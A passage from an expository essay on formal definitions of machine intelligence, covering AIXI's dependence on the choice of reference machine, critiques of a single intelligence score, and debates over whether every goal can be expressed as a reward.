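Leike and Hutter found no general guarantee of this kind. They began with any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and designed an environment to enforce it. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments. If the agent ever does anything else, it receives no reward from then on, which they call going to hell. They then chose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so the environment gets a very high weight.

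Suppose the weights make AIXI consider this environment ten times as likely as the ordinary mixture. It then assigns a probability of 10/11, about 0.91, to going to hell if it disobeys. Disobeying can therefore earn at most about 0.09 of the maximum reward in expectation, so AIXI will keep doing nothing as long as it expects at least 0.1 of the maximum from doing nothing. It never learns that the threat is empty, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for an agent that obeys.

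The same method can make AIXI imitate a program that correctly predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence. Its average reward is then 1/3, compared with 1/2 for random guessing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice of weights that prevents AIXItl, a computationally limited version of AIXI, from taking any action.

Scores are just as easy to manipulate by changing the reference machine. An agent that does nothing can get almost the highest possible score under one machine, and AIXI can get almost the lowest under another. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concludes with Leike that it is "a relative theory of intelligence".

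Such contrived machines could be excluded, for example by requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines mathematically, by how easily machines simulate one another, and found that his method has no solution. A wide range of simple machines might still agree about most pairs of agents, as Legg and Hutter expected but did not prove.

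AIXI also does better if it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In the example above, the agent would pick the hypothesis without hell about one time in eleven, so it would eventually disobey and discover that nothing happens. If hell were real, disobeying would ruin the agent. Even with more exploration, the score still depends on the reference machine.

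Giving every environment equal weight would not work, because the "no free lunch" theorem for search and optimization shows that all methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts the same. Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible, and Legg and Hutter answered that it doesn't apply because their weights are unequal. Their answer makes it more important to justify the particular weights they chose. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes universal intelligence as a single-number measure of decision-making performance and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it. The razor may be a good rule for choosing among explanations, but that doesn't show that success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one.

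### Agent and context

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) object to giving the agent a score, and they name universal intelligence among the measures they oppose. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition usually belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, language and other agents. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a socket. Properly connected, the three have a disposition to light any bulb screwed in, but no single part or pair has it. From this they infer that intelligence is tied to particular contexts and tasks, and that agents cannot be compared on one scale.

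Legg and Hutter's formula already accounts for part of this, since V(π, μ) measures how one agent does in one environment. In the toy example, A does better in one environment and B in the other two. The disagreement is about adding these results together. A defender could say that a wire has its own conductivity, which engineers can measure and compare without a bulb, and that an agent may likewise contribute steadily across many contexts. This is plausible for agents that do well almost everywhere. For agents with different strengths, the ranking again depends on how the contexts are weighted.

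### Can every goal be a reward?

Universal intelligence covers goals in general only if every goal can be expressed as a reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Richard Sutton's 2004 statement of this idea, the *reward hypothesis*, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal that an agent receives.

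Rewards can express distinctions that a simple goal leaves out. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behavior but doesn't rank the failures, even though walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. A designer can express the difference by giving the fire a negative reward.

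Abel and colleagues then looked for tasks that rewards cannot express. They considered *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the present state, the action and the next state. Suppose a robot passes two lamps in turn, leaving each one on or off, and its owner wants the lamps to match. If the state records only which lamp the robot has reached, no Markov reward works. Leaving the second lamp on must earn more than leaving it off if the first is on, and less if the first is off, but the reward cannot depend on the first lamp because the state does not record whether it is on.

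Some failures depend on how strictly the reward has to match the task. One of Abel and colleagues' examples has two states with two actions in each, and three of the four possible combinations are acceptable. This is like a guard who may skip either of two doors but not both. If all the acceptable patrols must earn the same reward, then checking a door must earn the same as skipping it, so skipping both doors earns just as much. If the acceptable patrols only have to earn more than the bad one, a reward of 1 for each checked door is enough, giving totals of 2 for checking both, 1 for checking only one, and 0 for checking neither.

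Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviors, a ranking of behaviors, and a ranking of sequences of events. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or determine that none exists.

The owner of the lamps could solve the problem by adding the first lamp's setting to the state, or by letting the reward depend on the past. Abel and colleagues set aside history-dependent rewards, partly because learning from them becomes much harder as the history gets longer. But Legg and Hutter's environments can use the whole history to determine each reward. Matching the lamps is therefore not a problem for universal intelligence, though it is for a reinforcement learner that receives too little information about the past.

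Other goals are harder to express as rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Always keeping a way back to the starting point would be a modal task. As an example of risk, suppose someone values a total income of x at √x. The first $100 is worth 10, but $100 added to $300 is worth only about 2.7, so the right reward for a payment depends on earlier payments.

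Michael Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They started from preferences instead of rewards. Four of their conditions are the standard ones that economists use to derive a scale of utility:

- **Completeness.** Of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
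- **Independence.** A preference for A over B does not change when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A fifth condition concerns time. Without discounting, it requires a coin toss between "event t, then future A" and "future B" to be exactly as good as a coin toss between "event t, then future B" and "future A". The event must therefore add the same amount whatever follows it. With discounting, the probabilities change but the idea is similar. If the preferences meet all five conditions, a reward r and a discount γ exist such that

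value of (t, then a future) = r(t) + γ(t) × value of that future.

Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on which goals meet the conditions. Suppose a company wants its robot to deliver parcels but will not accept even the slightest extra risk of injury for any number of deliveries. This goal violates continuity, and no finite penalty for an injury expresses it exactly. A parent with one treat and two children might rather toss a coin than choose either child. This preference violates independence if the only outcomes are which child gets the treat, because under independence a coin toss cannot be better than both of its results.

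Defenders of the hypothesis can describe the outcomes more finely, so that "got the treat after a fair toss" differs from "got the treat because a parent chose". They can also make the penalty for injury enormous. These changes allow a reward to represent many of the problem goals, but if outcomes can be redescribed until some reward fits, the hypothesis becomes nearly unfalsifiable. Its practical value depends on whether the reward is simple enough for a designer to write down and an agent to learn from.

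### Is reward enough?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing total reward may be enough to explain intelligence and the abilities that go with it. This claim is bolder than the reward hypothesis because it concerns the origin of abilities rather than the form of goals.

The psychologist Stephen Hanson questioned Sutton about it in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). He doubted that reward explains how children learn language, because the reward is hard to identify. A child may keep making a grammatical mistake even after a parent corrects it. Hanson also thought the theory needed to explain how agents form internal models of the world. Sutton agreed that agents need models but replied that the paper was about the problem, not the solution. In his view, reward specifies the problem well enough to drive an agent to build a model,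 because the agent needs one to get the reward.

In the same conversation, Sutton combined McCarthy's definition with reward. He said that the modern way to formulate a goal is as reward, so anything with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If that is a definition, no experiment can refute it, but the claim that reward in a rich environment would lead an agent to develop language, perception and social skills could turn out to be false.

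Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed the assumption that reward can be a single number. In a 2022 reply, "Scalar reward is not enough", they argued that people and animals pursue several objectives that one number doesn't adequately represent, and that agents which maximize one number carry unacceptable risks of unsafe behavior. Under Bowling's conditions, someone with several objectives can still use a single number if they are willing to trade each objective against the others at some rate, but not if they refuse all such trades.

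Language models complicate the case for "Reward is enough" because they acquire most of their command of language by predicting text, before any reinforcement learning. This shows that a machine can learn language without seeking reward, but not whether an agent that started with only reward could learn it too.
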